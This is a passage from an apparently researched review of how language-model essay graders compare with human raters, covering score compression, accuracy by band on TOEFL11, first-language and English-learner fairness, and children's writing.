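*LLM Judges as Raters* also covers 977 Brazilian essays scored from 0 to 1,000. Twelve models overrated the weakest fifth by an average of 62 points and underrated the strongest fifth by 216. The essays have only one set of human scores, so nobody can tell how much of these gaps is noise. The figures are best read as upper limits.

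Another check is to compare how widely the machine and human scores vary. This comparison must also allow for noise, which makes human scores more spread out than the true scores. At ELLIPSE's reliability of about 0.67, even a perfect grader's scores would have only about 82% of the human scores' standard deviation. In the results from Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B was fairly close to that figure when the prompt only named the traits, with between 74% and 90% of the human spread. When the prompt included the full rubric, the figure for grammar fell to 54%, which is much too low for noise in the human scores to explain. A normal spread does not prove that a grader is accurate, because the grader's own random errors also spread out its scores.

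*Comparing English Essay Scoring*, a conference paper from April 2026, used a third method on 1,244 essays by second-language writers from a Cambridge collection. It compared human scores with those of ChatGPT-4o and Gemma3-12B, a small downloadable model from Google. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of how closely raters' scores match) of 0.54. ChatGPT-4o's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.58. A Bland–Altman analysis, which plots the difference between two scores against their average, showed systematic discrepancies, especially at the top and bottom of the scale.

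A plot of this kind would show no trend for two equally noisy human raters, but it would show one for a perfect grader, because a perfect grader's scores vary less than noisy human scores do. The Cambridge result is therefore consistent with compression but is weaker evidence for it than the test with two raters.

### Accuracy by band on 12,100 TOEFL essays

All the graders so far were prompted rather than fine-tuned. In the largest test, fine-tuning did not remove compression, though it might be expected to, since the model learns from essays at every score. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, published in July 2026, Gayed tested the Gemma 3 27B grader, fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays that answered two questions. The test essays came from TOEFL11, a public collection of 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007 that answer eight other questions.

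At least two trained raters scored each TOEFL11 essay from 1 to 5, but the public collection gives only a proficiency band. The low band covers average scores from 1.0 to 2.0, medium from 2.5 to 3.5, and high from 4.0 to 5.0. Gemma gave scores in half points, which Gayed converted to the same bands.

| Human band | Essays | Gemma: low | Gemma: medium | Gemma: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,330 | 57.6% | 42.3% | 0.2% |
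| Medium | 6,568 | 4.1% | 84.9% | 11.0% |
| High | 4,202 | 0.0% | 27.0% | 73.0% |

Gemma was least accurate on the weakest writers and rated 42.3% of their essays medium instead of low. Its accuracy on low essays ranged from 53.5% to 62.1% across the eight questions and also varied with the writer's first language.

Much of this is not visible in the overall figures. Gemma put 77.8% of essays in the right band, but more than half the essays are medium and only 11% are low. If the three bands counted equally, its accuracy would be 71.8%. Gemma was also within one band of the human rating on 99.98% of essays, but a grader that called every essay medium would score 100% on that measure.

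The width of the bands may also explain some of the gap in accuracy between low and medium essays. If the raters gave an essay 2.0 and Gemma gave it 2.5, Gemma's score counts as an error, while a larger difference, such as 1.0 from the raters and 2.0 from Gemma, counts as correct. Scores tend to cluster towards the middle of a scale, so many of the low essays were probably at 2.0, next to the boundary. Gemma's score for an essay at 3.0 can be half a point off in either direction and stay in the medium band. The collection does not include the original scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

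Noise in the human ratings will also have put some essays in the wrong band. But a second panel of equally noisy raters should move about as many essays into the low band as out of it. Gemma moved 564 out and 268 in, so it put fewer essays in the low band than another human panel probably would. A perfect grader would also show some of this imbalance, because true scores are less spread out than noisy ones.

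Gemma was off by two bands on only two essays, both of which the raters had scored low and Gemma scored high. Gayed read them and found fairly proficient writing that broke off mid-sentence. The raters may have seen something the collection does not preserve, or the essays may have been unfinished.

*Beyond the Score* (2025), another study of TOEFL11, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Llama-3 8B put 77% of essays in the right band and had an F1 score of 0.77. For each band, F1 combines the share of the band's essays that the grader placed there with the share of essays placed there that belonged. *Beyond the Score* treats the small gap between accuracy and F1 as confirmation that its models did not overuse any one band. Gayed's results show that a small gap is not enough evidence. Gemma's F1, calculated from the table above and weighted by the size of each band, is 0.78, the same as its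 accuracy, yet Gemma moved more than two in five low essays up to medium.

### A case where weak essays did better

In *Specialists or Generalists?*, Idowu and Almasoud (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 450 essays from ASAP 2.0. In one arrangement, the model read the rubric and gave a single score. In the other, it ran four times per essay. One run each scored content, structure and language, and a fourth combined the results under strict rules. If any of the three scores was a 1, the final score had to be 1, and if any was a 2, the final score could be no higher than 3. They tested both arrangements with and without 12 scored example essays, two for each score. The table gives the percentage of essays on which the final score exactly matched the human score.

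| Human score | Essays | Single score, no examples | Single score, examples | Combined score, no examples | Combined score, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 120 | 55.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 168 | 57.7% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 52.4% |
| 4 | 103 | 42.7% | 61.2% | 34.0% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 26 | 7.7% | 30.8% | 11.5% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

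When a model misgrades an essay that humans scored 1, it always scores it too high. GPT-5.1 overrated 63% of these essays with a plain prompt and 27% with combined scoring and examples. With combined scoring and examples, it was also more accurate on these essays than at any other level. Even with the plain prompt, it did about as well on essays scored 2 as on those scored 3, and the worst results were for strong writers.

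The improvement on the weakest essays is promising but uncertain, because it rests on only 30 essays. A 95% confidence interval around the 73.3% runs from about 56% to 86%. The rules also lower scores, which is bound to identify more weak essays, and the accuracy figure for essays scored 1 leaves out any better essays that the rules wrongly lowered to a 1. Still, the result shows that overrating weak work depends partly on how the grader is set up. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the newest models in these tests, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

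### What a wrong score costs a weak writer

A score that is too high does harm when writers need a low score to get help, though a writer who only needs to pass may be glad of it. If a college used Gayed's grader to offer extra teaching to everyone in the low band, it would miss 564 of the 1,330 writers whom human raters placed in that band. It would offer teaching to 1,034 people, including 268 whom the raters had placed in the medium band.

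The same error can put a learner in a class that is too hard. Compression also makes a weak writer's progress look smaller than it is, so it is harder to tell whether teaching is working. Ranking pupils avoids some of these problems, since a grader that compresses scores evenly still keeps writers in the right order. But most graders give whole or half points, so compression creates ties, and a teacher may not be able to tell the pupils who most need help from those just above them.

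A harsh grader causes a different problem by failing essays that should pass. *LLM Judges as Raters* set a pass mark of 4 out of 6 on ASAP Task 1 and used the second human rater's score to decide which essays should have passed. By that standard, the median model wrongly failed 66% of all essays in the set, compared with 4% for the first human rater. A school that used such a grader to look for struggling writers would probably find most of them, but it would also flag a much larger number of pupils who were doing fine.

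## Testing a grader on writers with different first languages

Average scores on English tests differ a good deal between speakers of different languages, so score compression alone can make a grader overrate some groups and underrate others. To find out whether first language itself affects the score, researchers have to compare writers of equal proficiency.

### Comparing writers at the same level

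The TOEFL11 collection has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. Human raters placed 26.9% of the Arabic speakers' essays in the low band and 18.1% in the high band, compared with 1.4% and 61.2% for German speakers. Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues (2013, *TOEFL11*) built the collection mainly for research on guessing a writer's first language from a text. They decided against giving every language the same mix of scores because they saw differences in proficiency as a real feature of the groups. The percentages describe people who took TOEFL in 2006 and 2007 and agreed to research use of their essays, not Arabic or German speakers in general.

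Suppose a grader had the same error rates in each band as Gayed's fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, and those rates didn't vary by first language. It would put 17% of the Arabic speakers' essays in too high a band and 7% in too low a band. For German speakers, it would put 5% too high and 18% too low. From group averages alone, this grader would appear to favour Arabic speakers over German speakers, but within each band Gemma itself favoured German speakers over Arabic speakers.

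The same caution applies to groups defined in other ways. The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, described an ETS test in which GPT-4o scored 13,121 essays by US pupils on a six-point scale. GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, while human raters gave 3.7, and it marked Asian American pupils down by about a quarter of a point more than pupils overall. But the human raters gave Asian American pupils an average of 4.3, and compression lowers high scores the most. If GPT-4o's score rose by only about 0.6 of a point for each extra point from the human raters, compression would account for the whole extra quarter point.

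### Gemma's results for 11 languages

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed reports Gemma's accuracy for each language and band. The last column of the table compares Gemma's scores for each group with its average score for all essays in the same human band. The differences are in standard deviations, and a positive figure means Gemma scored the group above that average.

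| First language | Essays in high band | QWK | Accuracy, low band | Accuracy, medium band | Accuracy, high band | Offset within band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | 0.531 | 20.0% | 63.6% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| French | 41.8% | 0.628 | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | 0.629 | 34.5% | 79.3% | 79.8% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 0.671 | 44.3% | 84.2% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
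| Turkish | 35.8% | 0.706 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 74.4% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 28.5% | 0.681 | 53.7% | 83.9% | 70.6% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 0.671 | 46.8% | 89.2% | 68.6% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | 0.625 | 57.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 0.687 | 59.5% | 89.8% | 59.3% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 0.679 | 63.9% | 91.9% | 51.6% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23.0% | 0.703 | 74.0% | 88.5% | 57.7% | −0.34 |

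Gemma's QWK ranged from 0.531 for German speakers to 0.706 for Turkish speakers. A little under half of that gap comes from the mix of scores in each group, because the German speakers' scores cover a narrow range. A grader with Gemma's overall error rates in each band, and no first-language effect, would reach a QWK of about 0.61 for German speakers and 0.69 for Turkish speakers. Most of the rest of the gap comes from the medium band, where Gemma misplaced 36% of the German speakers' essays.

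This problem doesn't show in overall accuracy. Gemma put 76.5% of the German speakers' essays in the right band, close to its 77.8% for all essays, because so many of the German speakers' essays were in the high band, where Gemma graded them well. If each language group had the same mix of bands as the whole collection, Gemma's accuracy would be about 66% for German speakers and between 74% and 79% for every other group. The 20.0% for the German low band comes from only 15 essays, but that band has little weight in the calculation.

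Gayed also grouped the languages by region. Within each band, Gemma scored writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish higher than those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Gemma scores in half points, so a gap of 0.30 is equivalent to adding half a point to three in five essays. The languages came in nearly the same order in all three bands, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

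However, region is only a rough guide. Hindi speakers had almost the same offset as French speakers, and Arabic speakers almost the same as Chinese speakers. The offset for Italian speakers was close to zero.

### How one shift can raise and lower accuracy

Gemma graded low-band essays by Korean speakers more accurately than those by any other group, at 74.0% compared with 57.6% for all writers. But its accuracy on Korean speakers' high-band essays was only 57.7%, compared with 73.0% for all writers.

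A single downward shift in scores produces both results. The low band ends at 2.0 and the medium band starts at 2.5. Like many graders, Gemma tends to overrate weak essays, so it might give 2.5 to an essay that human raters scored 2.0, which puts the essay in the wrong band. If it scores Korean speakers half a point lower, the same essay gets 2.0 and falls in the correct band. An essay that raters scored 4.0 is at the bottom of the high band, so taking half a point off moves it to 3.5, in the medium band. Gemma already tends to underrate strong essays, so the shift increases that error.

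The same effect appears in the low band when first languages are grouped by region. Gemma placed 51.7% of the low-band essays by writers with a European first language in a higher band, compared with 34.0% of those by writers with an East Asian first language.

Gemma put 42% of Korean speakers' high-band essays in too low a band, compared with 14% of German speakers', even though Korean speakers had the second-highest QWK and overall accuracy of the 11 groups. A university that relied on Gemma's grades and required a high-band score would turn away many Korean speakers whom human raters would have let in. A college using the same grades to find students who need extra teaching would miss fewer Korean speakers than speakers of other languages.

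### Hidden differences in quality, or bias?

Gayed gives two possible explanations for the gap, and both could be partly right. One is that the bands are too coarse to show real differences in quality. The high band runs from 4.0 to 5.0, so if the German speakers' essays in it were mostly near 5.0 and the Korean speakers' mostly near 4.0, an accurate grader would score the German speakers higher. The other is that Gemma is biased. It may give more weight than the rubric warrants to features that are common among speakers of certain languages, such as a way of organising an argument or a typical error.

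Within each band, Gemma tended to give higher scores to groups with a larger share of their essays in the raters' high band, and the correlation between the two columns of the table is 0.94. An unbiased grader should produce a similar pattern, because a group with a higher average will usually have more essays near the top of each band. Bias could also produce it, if speakers of languages closer to English both do better on the test and write in ways that raise Gemma's scores.

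A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap the bands could hide. If human scores in each region follow a bell curve, the share of essays in each band implies that European-language writers average about 0.47 of a point more than East Asian-language writers. It also implies that they average about 0.01, 0.08 and 0.15 of a point more within the low, medium and high bands. Noise in the human scores adds to this, as it does whenever researchers match groups with different averages on their human scores. For a perfect grader:

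expected gap within a band = reliability × gap in human scores within the band + (1 − reliability) × overall gap

With a reliability of 0.8, hidden differences in quality would be expected to produce gaps of about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.21 points in the low, medium and high bands. Gemma's gaps were 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30, so these differences could account for about half of the gap in the low and medium bands and 70% of it in the high band. If reliability were lower, they could account for more. But Gemma also compresses scores, which should make its gaps smaller than a perfect grader's, so bias may account for more of the gap than these figures suggest.

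A group can have a positive offset even if Gemma did not overrate it on average. Hindi speakers had the third-highest offset, yet Gemma put 130 of their high-band essays in too low a band. It also misplaced 19 of their low-band essays and 89 of their medium-band ones, but even if it placed all 108 of those too high, it underrated more of the group's essays than it overrated.

The language groups contributed very unequal numbers of the 480 essays used to fine-tune Gemma, but this is unlikely to explain the offsets. Korean speakers wrote 56 of the essays and Spanish speakers 52, yet their offsets were −0.34 and +0.11. Chinese speakers wrote the most, 83, and had a negative offset. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between training share and offset was −0.43, which is not statistically significant. The offsets could still come from a bias in the human scores on those essays or in the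 much larger body of text that Google used to build Gemma.

Differences in the essay questions explain little of the 23-point gap in high-band accuracy between East Asian-language and European-language writers either. Gemma was least accurate on high-band essays about travelling with a tour guide, and East Asian-language writers answered that question about twice as often as European-language writers, but this would account for only about one percentage point of the gap. Essay length doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Word counts published by Blanchard and colleagues show that Chinese and Spanish speakers both averaged about 360 words, although far more of the Spanish speakers' essays were in the high band. At equal proficiency, then, the Chinese speakers probably wrote slightly more, and Gemma still scored them lower.

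Gayed says that either the original half-point scores from ETS or new ratings of a sample of the essays would help settle the question. The original scores would show whether human raters also scored European-language writers higher within each band, but they would not remove rater noise. To estimate and subtract that noise, researchers would need two new raters to independently score several hundred essays from each region. If Gemma still scored European-language writers higher after that correction, bias would be the likelier explanation, assuming the raters themselves were fair.

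### Tests of GPT models

A study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), which Gayed reviews, also found that a model's scores favoured German speakers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 TOEFL11 essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish, then tested it on 880 others, 220 from each group. The model scored all four groups higher than the human raters did. The gap was largest for German speakers, with a standardised mean difference of +0.29, while ETS's suggested limit for a group is 0.10. Only the Spanish speakers' results met the ETS thresholds that the study applied.

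The study did not compare the groups at equal proficiency, and some combinations of language and level had as few as four essays. Liu, Qi and Lu linked the low agreement for Chinese speakers to the larger share of low-level essays in that group. In *Comparing GPT-based approaches in automated writing evaluation* (2025), the same three researchers found that GPT models did worse when some score levels were rare or when the test essays differed from the training essays.

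Unequal proficiency is a poor explanation for the German result, though, because German speakers tend to score high and compression would make a grader underrate them. The model was also trained on German speakers' essays with their human scores, and it still overrated the group. Part of the +0.29 must come from the model's tendency to overrate essays in general, but the result strengthens the case that language models overvalue something in German speakers' writing.

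In an earlier Duolingo study, Yancey and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 for fairness on 2,457 essays by speakers of seven first languages. GPT-4 scored the essays about 0.15 of a CEFR level too high on average, and this signed error did not differ significantly by language. Its agreement with human ratings, measured by QWK, ranged from 0.66 for Telugu speakers to 0.89 for Spanish speakers. The study is easy to cite for opposite conclusions. In the abstract, the researchers warn that agreement can vary with the test-taker's first language, while in the conclusion they write that GPT-4 showed no bias in favour of any group. Both statements are accurate, because the first refers to QWK and the second to signed error.

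Differences in the spread of scores explain part of the range in QWK. Human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.04 for Telugu speakers and 1.56 for Arabic speakers. If the Telugu speakers' ratings had been as spread out as the Arabic speakers', and GPT-4's errors had stayed the same size, its QWK for Telugu speakers would have been about 0.85. Yancey and colleagues therefore reweighted the essays so that every language had the same distribution of human ratings. Agreement was still lower for Chinese, Telugu and Bengali speakers than for Spanish speakers. GPT-4 may have been less precise on those three groups' essays, or the human ratings may have been less reliable, but too few essays had two ratings to tell which. The study found no sign that GPT-4 favoured any language group, though with about 350 essays per language it could have missed a small bias. It also did not show that GPT-4 was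 equally accurate for every group.

Other early tests provide less evidence about first language. Mizumoto and Eguchi (2023) had GPT-3 score all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays but, as Gayed notes, did not report results by language. Tate and colleagues (2024) tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three collections of writing without giving them example essays. Gayed reports that agreement with human scores was moderate at best, with a weighted kappa of 0.58 for "non-English learners", presumably pupils not classed as English learners. Grouping pupils this way does not reveal whether speakers of particular languages fared better. Yang and colleagues compared native with non-native writers and found larger errors for the non-native writers on essays where GPT-4o had correctly guessed the writer's background.

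GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemma 3 are well behind the models of late 2026, and a newer model could show a different pattern. Test providers also cannot assume that someone else has already compared groups of test-takers. LanguageCert, which runs English exams, leaves that comparison to the third phase of its validation programme, according to *Operational validation evidence for the LanguageCert automated writing scoring system Phase 1*.

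### Older graders and human raters

Automated graders showed differences by first language long before language models, and these have not always favoured speakers of European languages. *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (Burstein and Chodorow, 1999) tested e-rater, ETS's feature-based grader, on about 1,100 essays scored from 1 to 6. On two essay questions, e-rater scored Spanish speakers 0.26 and 0.38 of a point lower than human raters did, and Arabic speakers about 0.15 lower on both. It scored Chinese speakers 0.03 and 0.12 higher. The human raters gave Chinese and Spanish speakers similar average scores, so compression cannot explain why e-rater scored one group higher than the humans did and the other lower.

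Burstein and Chodorow found no significant difference between language groups in how often e-rater came within one point of the human score. That is weak evidence of equal treatment, since a program that gave every essay a 4 would have come within one point about 84% of the time.

Later studies found little difference between e-rater and human scores for most groups. *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) reports that e-rater reproduced the differences between countries in human scores. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) found that average e-rater and human scores on the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, were almost identical for most groups. The exception was mainland China, where e-rater gave much higher scores than human raters did. Essays from Taiwan showed no such difference, although the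 two places share a language, so something other than first language, such as test preparation, was probably involved.

Either the machine or the human raters can cause a gap between their scores. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for the causes of such gaps on an earlier version of the GRE. Human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater added up all its features with fixed weights. A rater might refuse a high score to any essay without a clear argument, while fixed weights would let good grammar make up for the missing argument. The gap between human and machine scores would then vary between groups with different mixes of strengths.

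In a large study of human scores, first language made almost no difference. *Comparability of TOEFL-CBT Writing Prompts for Different Native Language Groups* (Lee, Breland and Muraki, 2004) compared East Asian with European test-takers on 81 TOEFL essay questions. The study matched people on their combined scores for reading, listening and grammar, so the matching did not depend on the essay ratings. About a third of the questions showed a statistically significant difference between the groups, but every difference was too small to matter. An earlier version (Lee, Breland and Muraki, 2002) used 262,034 essays, enough for very small differences to reach significance.

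Researchers could test a language-model grader in the same way. If East Asian and European writers with equal reading, listening and grammar scores got similar essay scores from human raters but different scores from the grader, hidden differences in essay quality would be a much less convincing explanation for the grader's gap.

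## Testing a grader on children's writing

Teenagers and adults wrote most of the essays in the large public collections, and ASAP, ELLIPSE and PERSUADE contain no essays from below grade 6. Younger children write differently and their teachers expect less of them, so a grader that was accurate on those collections may not be accurate in a primary classroom.

### How children's texts differ

Michael Hardy's *Autoscoring Anticlimax* reprints a third-grader's story about astronauts. The pupil writes "exersiez" for "exercise" and "finnaly" for "finally", and runs many of the spoken lines together without full stops. Hardy notes that children often spell words by sound. A person can usually work out what they mean, but a language model may have seen few examples of the same spelling. A model can still sometimes work out the word. When Hardy asked ChatGPT to mark the story, it corrected "anctiqued"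 to "questioned", which fits the sentence.

School answers can also be very short. Hardy's meta-analysis covers ten school test questions, with average answer lengths ranging from 24 to 59 tokens (words or pieces of words). One misread word matters more in an answer this short than in a full essay.

The standard changes with age too. According to Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Spring RLA Extended Constructed Response Rubrics* (2025), the Texas state tests give full marks for conventions, which include spelling, grammar and punctuation, when an essay shows "Correct Use of Grade-Level Conventions". A spelling mistake that loses an eighth-grader a mark may be acceptable in grade 3, so a grader needs to know the pupil's grade and what teachers expect in that grade. Under the same rubric, an essay that gets zero for the development of its ideas automatically gets zero for conventions.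 If a grader can't make out what a child is trying to say, the child could lose marks on both.

Automated scoring of young pupils' work is already routine in some places. According to the Texas Education Agency, an automated engine gives the first score to written answers in the state's reading and language arts tests from grade 3 upward, and human scorers also review at least 25% of responses.

### Third- and fourth-graders

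Huang and Wilson's study, published in October 2025, is the most detailed test on young children's essays. Its 541 essays come from one US school district in spring 2018. The 233 third-graders read two short texts about national parks and explained what the parks are and why they matter. The 308 fourth-graders read about invertebrates and explained how crabs live. Professional raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as organisation and word choice, and added the scores to give a total between 6 and 30.

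Huang and Wilson gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 three versions of a prompt. The first contained the task and the rubric and told the model to reason step by step. The second also told the model to act as an experienced rater who knew how third- and fourth-graders write. The third added five sample essays with their scores. The table gives each grader's QWK with the first human rater on the total score. The last two columns show results for the third prompt, except for PEG, which doesn't use prompts.

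| Grader | First prompt | Third prompt | English language learners | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| PEG | – | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The gain from better prompting was larger than the difference between any two of the models. Part of the gain probably comes from the sample essays, which show a model how strict the raters were and what a good essay by an eight-year-old looks like. Mathew and colleagues found less consistent effects from similar additions. Even with the third prompt, GPT-4o matched the human total exactly on only 20% of essays, up from 14%.

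PEG did best, but it was also the best prepared, because its developers had trained it on many essays from the same grades and similar tasks. It combines more than 800 features of a text with machine learning. Huang works for Measurement Incorporated, the company behind PEG.

The human benchmark, a QWK of 0.91, is uncertain because only 57 essays had a second score. A 95% confidence interval, calculated as if QWK were a correlation, would run from about 0.85 to 0.95. All the machine graders fall below that range, so the gap between humans and machines is probably real, though its size is unclear.

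### Why the fairness measures disagree

All four graders had a lower QWK for English language learners than for other pupils, but the graders rank differently on other measures. The next table compares learners with other pupils on the total score. The last column shows the share of variation in error that learner status explains among pupils with the same human score. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Huang and Wilson did not test the QWK gaps for significance.

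| Grader | Gap in QWK | Gap in squared error | Gap in score difference | Variation explained, same human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.21 | 1.0%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.09 | +0.66 | −0.24 | 0.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.10 | +1.50 | −0.35 | 1.6%* |
| PEG | −0.11 | +6.29* | +0.69* | 0.6% |

PEG looks least fair in the first three columns and fairest in the last. Its lower QWK for learners comes at least partly from larger errors. If its typical error for other pupils were 3 points, a gap of 6.29 in squared error would make its typical error for learners about 3.9 points. GPT-4o's gap in QWK, by contrast, comes mostly from the narrower spread of the learners' scores.

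Huang and Wilson define the score difference as an absolute value, but their results suggest that they used signed error. Most errors on a single trait are likely to be zero or one point, and those numbers stay the same when squared. If the score difference were absolute, the gap between learners and other pupils should therefore be nearly the same on both measures. For Claude's organisation scores, however, the gap was +0.04 in squared error and −0.12 in score difference. PEG therefore probably scored learners more generously than other pupils, by about 0.7 of a point.

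Score compression could explain why that generosity mostly disappears when learners are compared with other pupils who have the same human score. Suppose human raters give learners 3 points less on average, and a grader adds 0.2 of a point for each point the human score drops. Learners then gain an average of 0.6 of a point relative to other pupils, but the grader adds the same amount for a learner and another pupil with the same human score. PEG's results fit this pattern.

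Suppose the grader also gives learners 0.8 of a point less than other pupils with the same human score. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving an overall difference of −0.2, which is close to GPT-4o's. The grader then looks fair on the overall measure but not on the conditional one. The same thing probably happened with the three language models, although the percentages in the last column don't show the direction of the difference.

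Noise in the human scores could explain some of the apparent marking down of learners. With a reliability of 0.9 and a gap of 3 points between the groups, even a perfect grader would seem to mark learners down by 0.3 of a point. PEG's 0.6% is also not very different from Gemini's 0.9%, so the contrast with PEG is weaker than the asterisks make it look. The contrast is clearer on the individual traits, where the figure was never above 0.4% for PEG but reached 2.6% for Claude's style scores.

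Learners made up 32% of grade 3 and 46% of grade 4, and each grade had its own task. A grader that was one point harsher on the crab essays would therefore appear about 0.14 of a point harsher on learners, even if it treated them the same as their classmates.

### Teenagers learning English abroad

In *A Comparative Study of the Human, Automated Scoring Model, and GPT-4 Ratings*, Suhan and Wolf (2026) tested graders on writing by young people learning English as a foreign language. The study uses 1,908 responses from the TOEFL Junior Writing test, which ETS designed for secondary-school pupils.

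*Exploring the Provision of Artificial Intelligence–Based Feedback for TOEFL Junior® Writing Practice* (Wolf, Suhan and Alderman, 2024) describes the test's three extended writing tasks. Pupils have seven minutes to reply to an email about school, ten to give an opinion, and ten to summarise a short academic talk. Each task has its own rubric, with scores from 0 to 4. ETS's operational engine, a feature-based grader trained on human ratings, scores all three.

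Suhan and Wolf prompted GPT-4 in two ways and compared both sets of scores, and those of the operational engine, with human ratings. GPT-4's performance was inconsistent, and how it compared with the engine and the raters depended on the measure, the type of task and the version of the test. A good result on opinion essays is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 would grade emails well, even for the same pupils. Its performance may vary partly because the tasks have different requirements. Wolf and colleagues point out, for example, that sentence fragments are sometimes appropriate in an email.

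### 890 results on short school answers

Hardy studied what makes a language model better or worse at scoring short answers, using 890 results from eight studies published between 2019 and 2026. All eight studies used the same ten questions from ASAP-SAS, a short-answer version of the ASAP competition. Five questions are about science and five are about reading passages. Hardy describes the answers as written by children, but most of the writers were in grade 10.

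Hardy used a regression to predict QWK from features of the question and the model, adjusting for differences between studies and training methods. How well human raters agreed on a question did not predict how well models scored it, but with only ten questions, a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

On one question, pupils had to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Human raters reached a QWK of 0.968 with each other, while the best model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 reached 0.495. Models often gave credit to pupils who wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which describe an emotion and an action rather than a lasting trait. Hardy tried adding the whole passage, more detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, but saw little improvement.

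Models did worse on reading questions in general. Hardy's estimate implies that a grader that would otherwise reach a QWK of 0.78 would reach only about 0.68 on these questions. A school that tests a grader on science answers should not expect the same accuracy on answers about a story.

GPT-style models also agreed less with human raters than BERT and similar models. A GPT-style model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, while BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Hardy thinks BERT's kind of training suits scoring better. The 0.37 gap reported in the abstract is a regression coefficient, not a difference in QWK. For a grader that would otherwise reach a QWK of 0.78, it corresponds to a drop to about 0.58. Hardy also warns that only the direction of these estimates is reliable.

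Fine-tuning may explain much of that gap. All 320 results from BERT and its relatives came from fine-tuned models, but only 80 of the 570 results from GPT-style models did. The regression controls for training method, but it has few fine-tuned GPT-style models to compare with BERT. The newest commercial model in the data is GPT-4.1 mini, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

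The finding most relevant to children's spelling is that agreement tended to be best when the tokenizer had a medium-sized vocabulary. The tokenizer is the part of a language model that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while an invented spelling breaks into several. Hardy suggests that a small vocabulary breaks unusual spellings into too many pieces, while a large one contains rare tokens that the model has barely seen in training.

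This explanation is plausible but untested. None of the regression's variables measures spelling, and Hardy acknowledges that vocabulary size is correlated with other differences between model families. The effect also disappeared in some versions of the regression. Spelling may matter less than this explanation implies, at least for some graders. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that one scoring system's average scores barely changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong.

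Hardy suspects that published results overstate how well the models grade. Of 75 papers that tested language models on these ten questions, 65 did not report QWK for all ten, and Hardy believes many researchers left out the questions on which their models did badly.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* also includes a demonstration of racial bias. In May 2024, Hardy gave ChatGPT the astronaut story twice, changing only whether the prompt described the pupil as "White" or "Black". The story got 1 out of 2 with the "White" label and 0 with the "Black" label. This is a single pair of responses, and ChatGPT can score the same essay differently from one attempt to the next. Testing whether the label made the difference would require many repetitions with each label, on many essays.

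### Comparing the same grader across ages

Neither Hardy's analysis nor Huang and Wilson's study shows whether a grader becomes less accurate as writers get younger, because Hardy's compares questions and models, and the essays in Huang and Wilson's come from two neighbouring grades. There is little evidence on the effect of age. The synthesis by Li and colleagues includes three studies of elementary pupils, which covered third-graders, fifth-graders, and kindergarten to grade 6.

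The effect of age is also hard to isolate. Pupils of different ages usually answer different questions, and comparing pupils with equal human scores doesn't help if a score of 3 represents weaker writing in grade 3 than in grade 8. A clean test would give several age groups the same task and have two human raters score each answer against the same standard.

The closest study is *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* by Henkel, Boxer and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to mark 1,710 short answers in science and history as correct or incorrect. The pupils were in Key Stages 2, 3 and 4 of the English school system, roughly ages 7 to 16. GPT-4 agreed with the teachers' final decision at a kappa of 0.70, while two teachers agreed with each other at 0.75.

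Key stage had little relationship with GPT-4's accuracy. The correlation was 0.08 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). But even a correlation this small can mean a difference that matters to a school. GPT-4 marked about 85% of answers correctly, and if each key stage supplied a third of the answers, a value of 0.08 would mean a gap of six or seven percentage points between the best and worst stages. For example, GPT-4 could have been wrong on 12% of answers in one stage and 18% in another.

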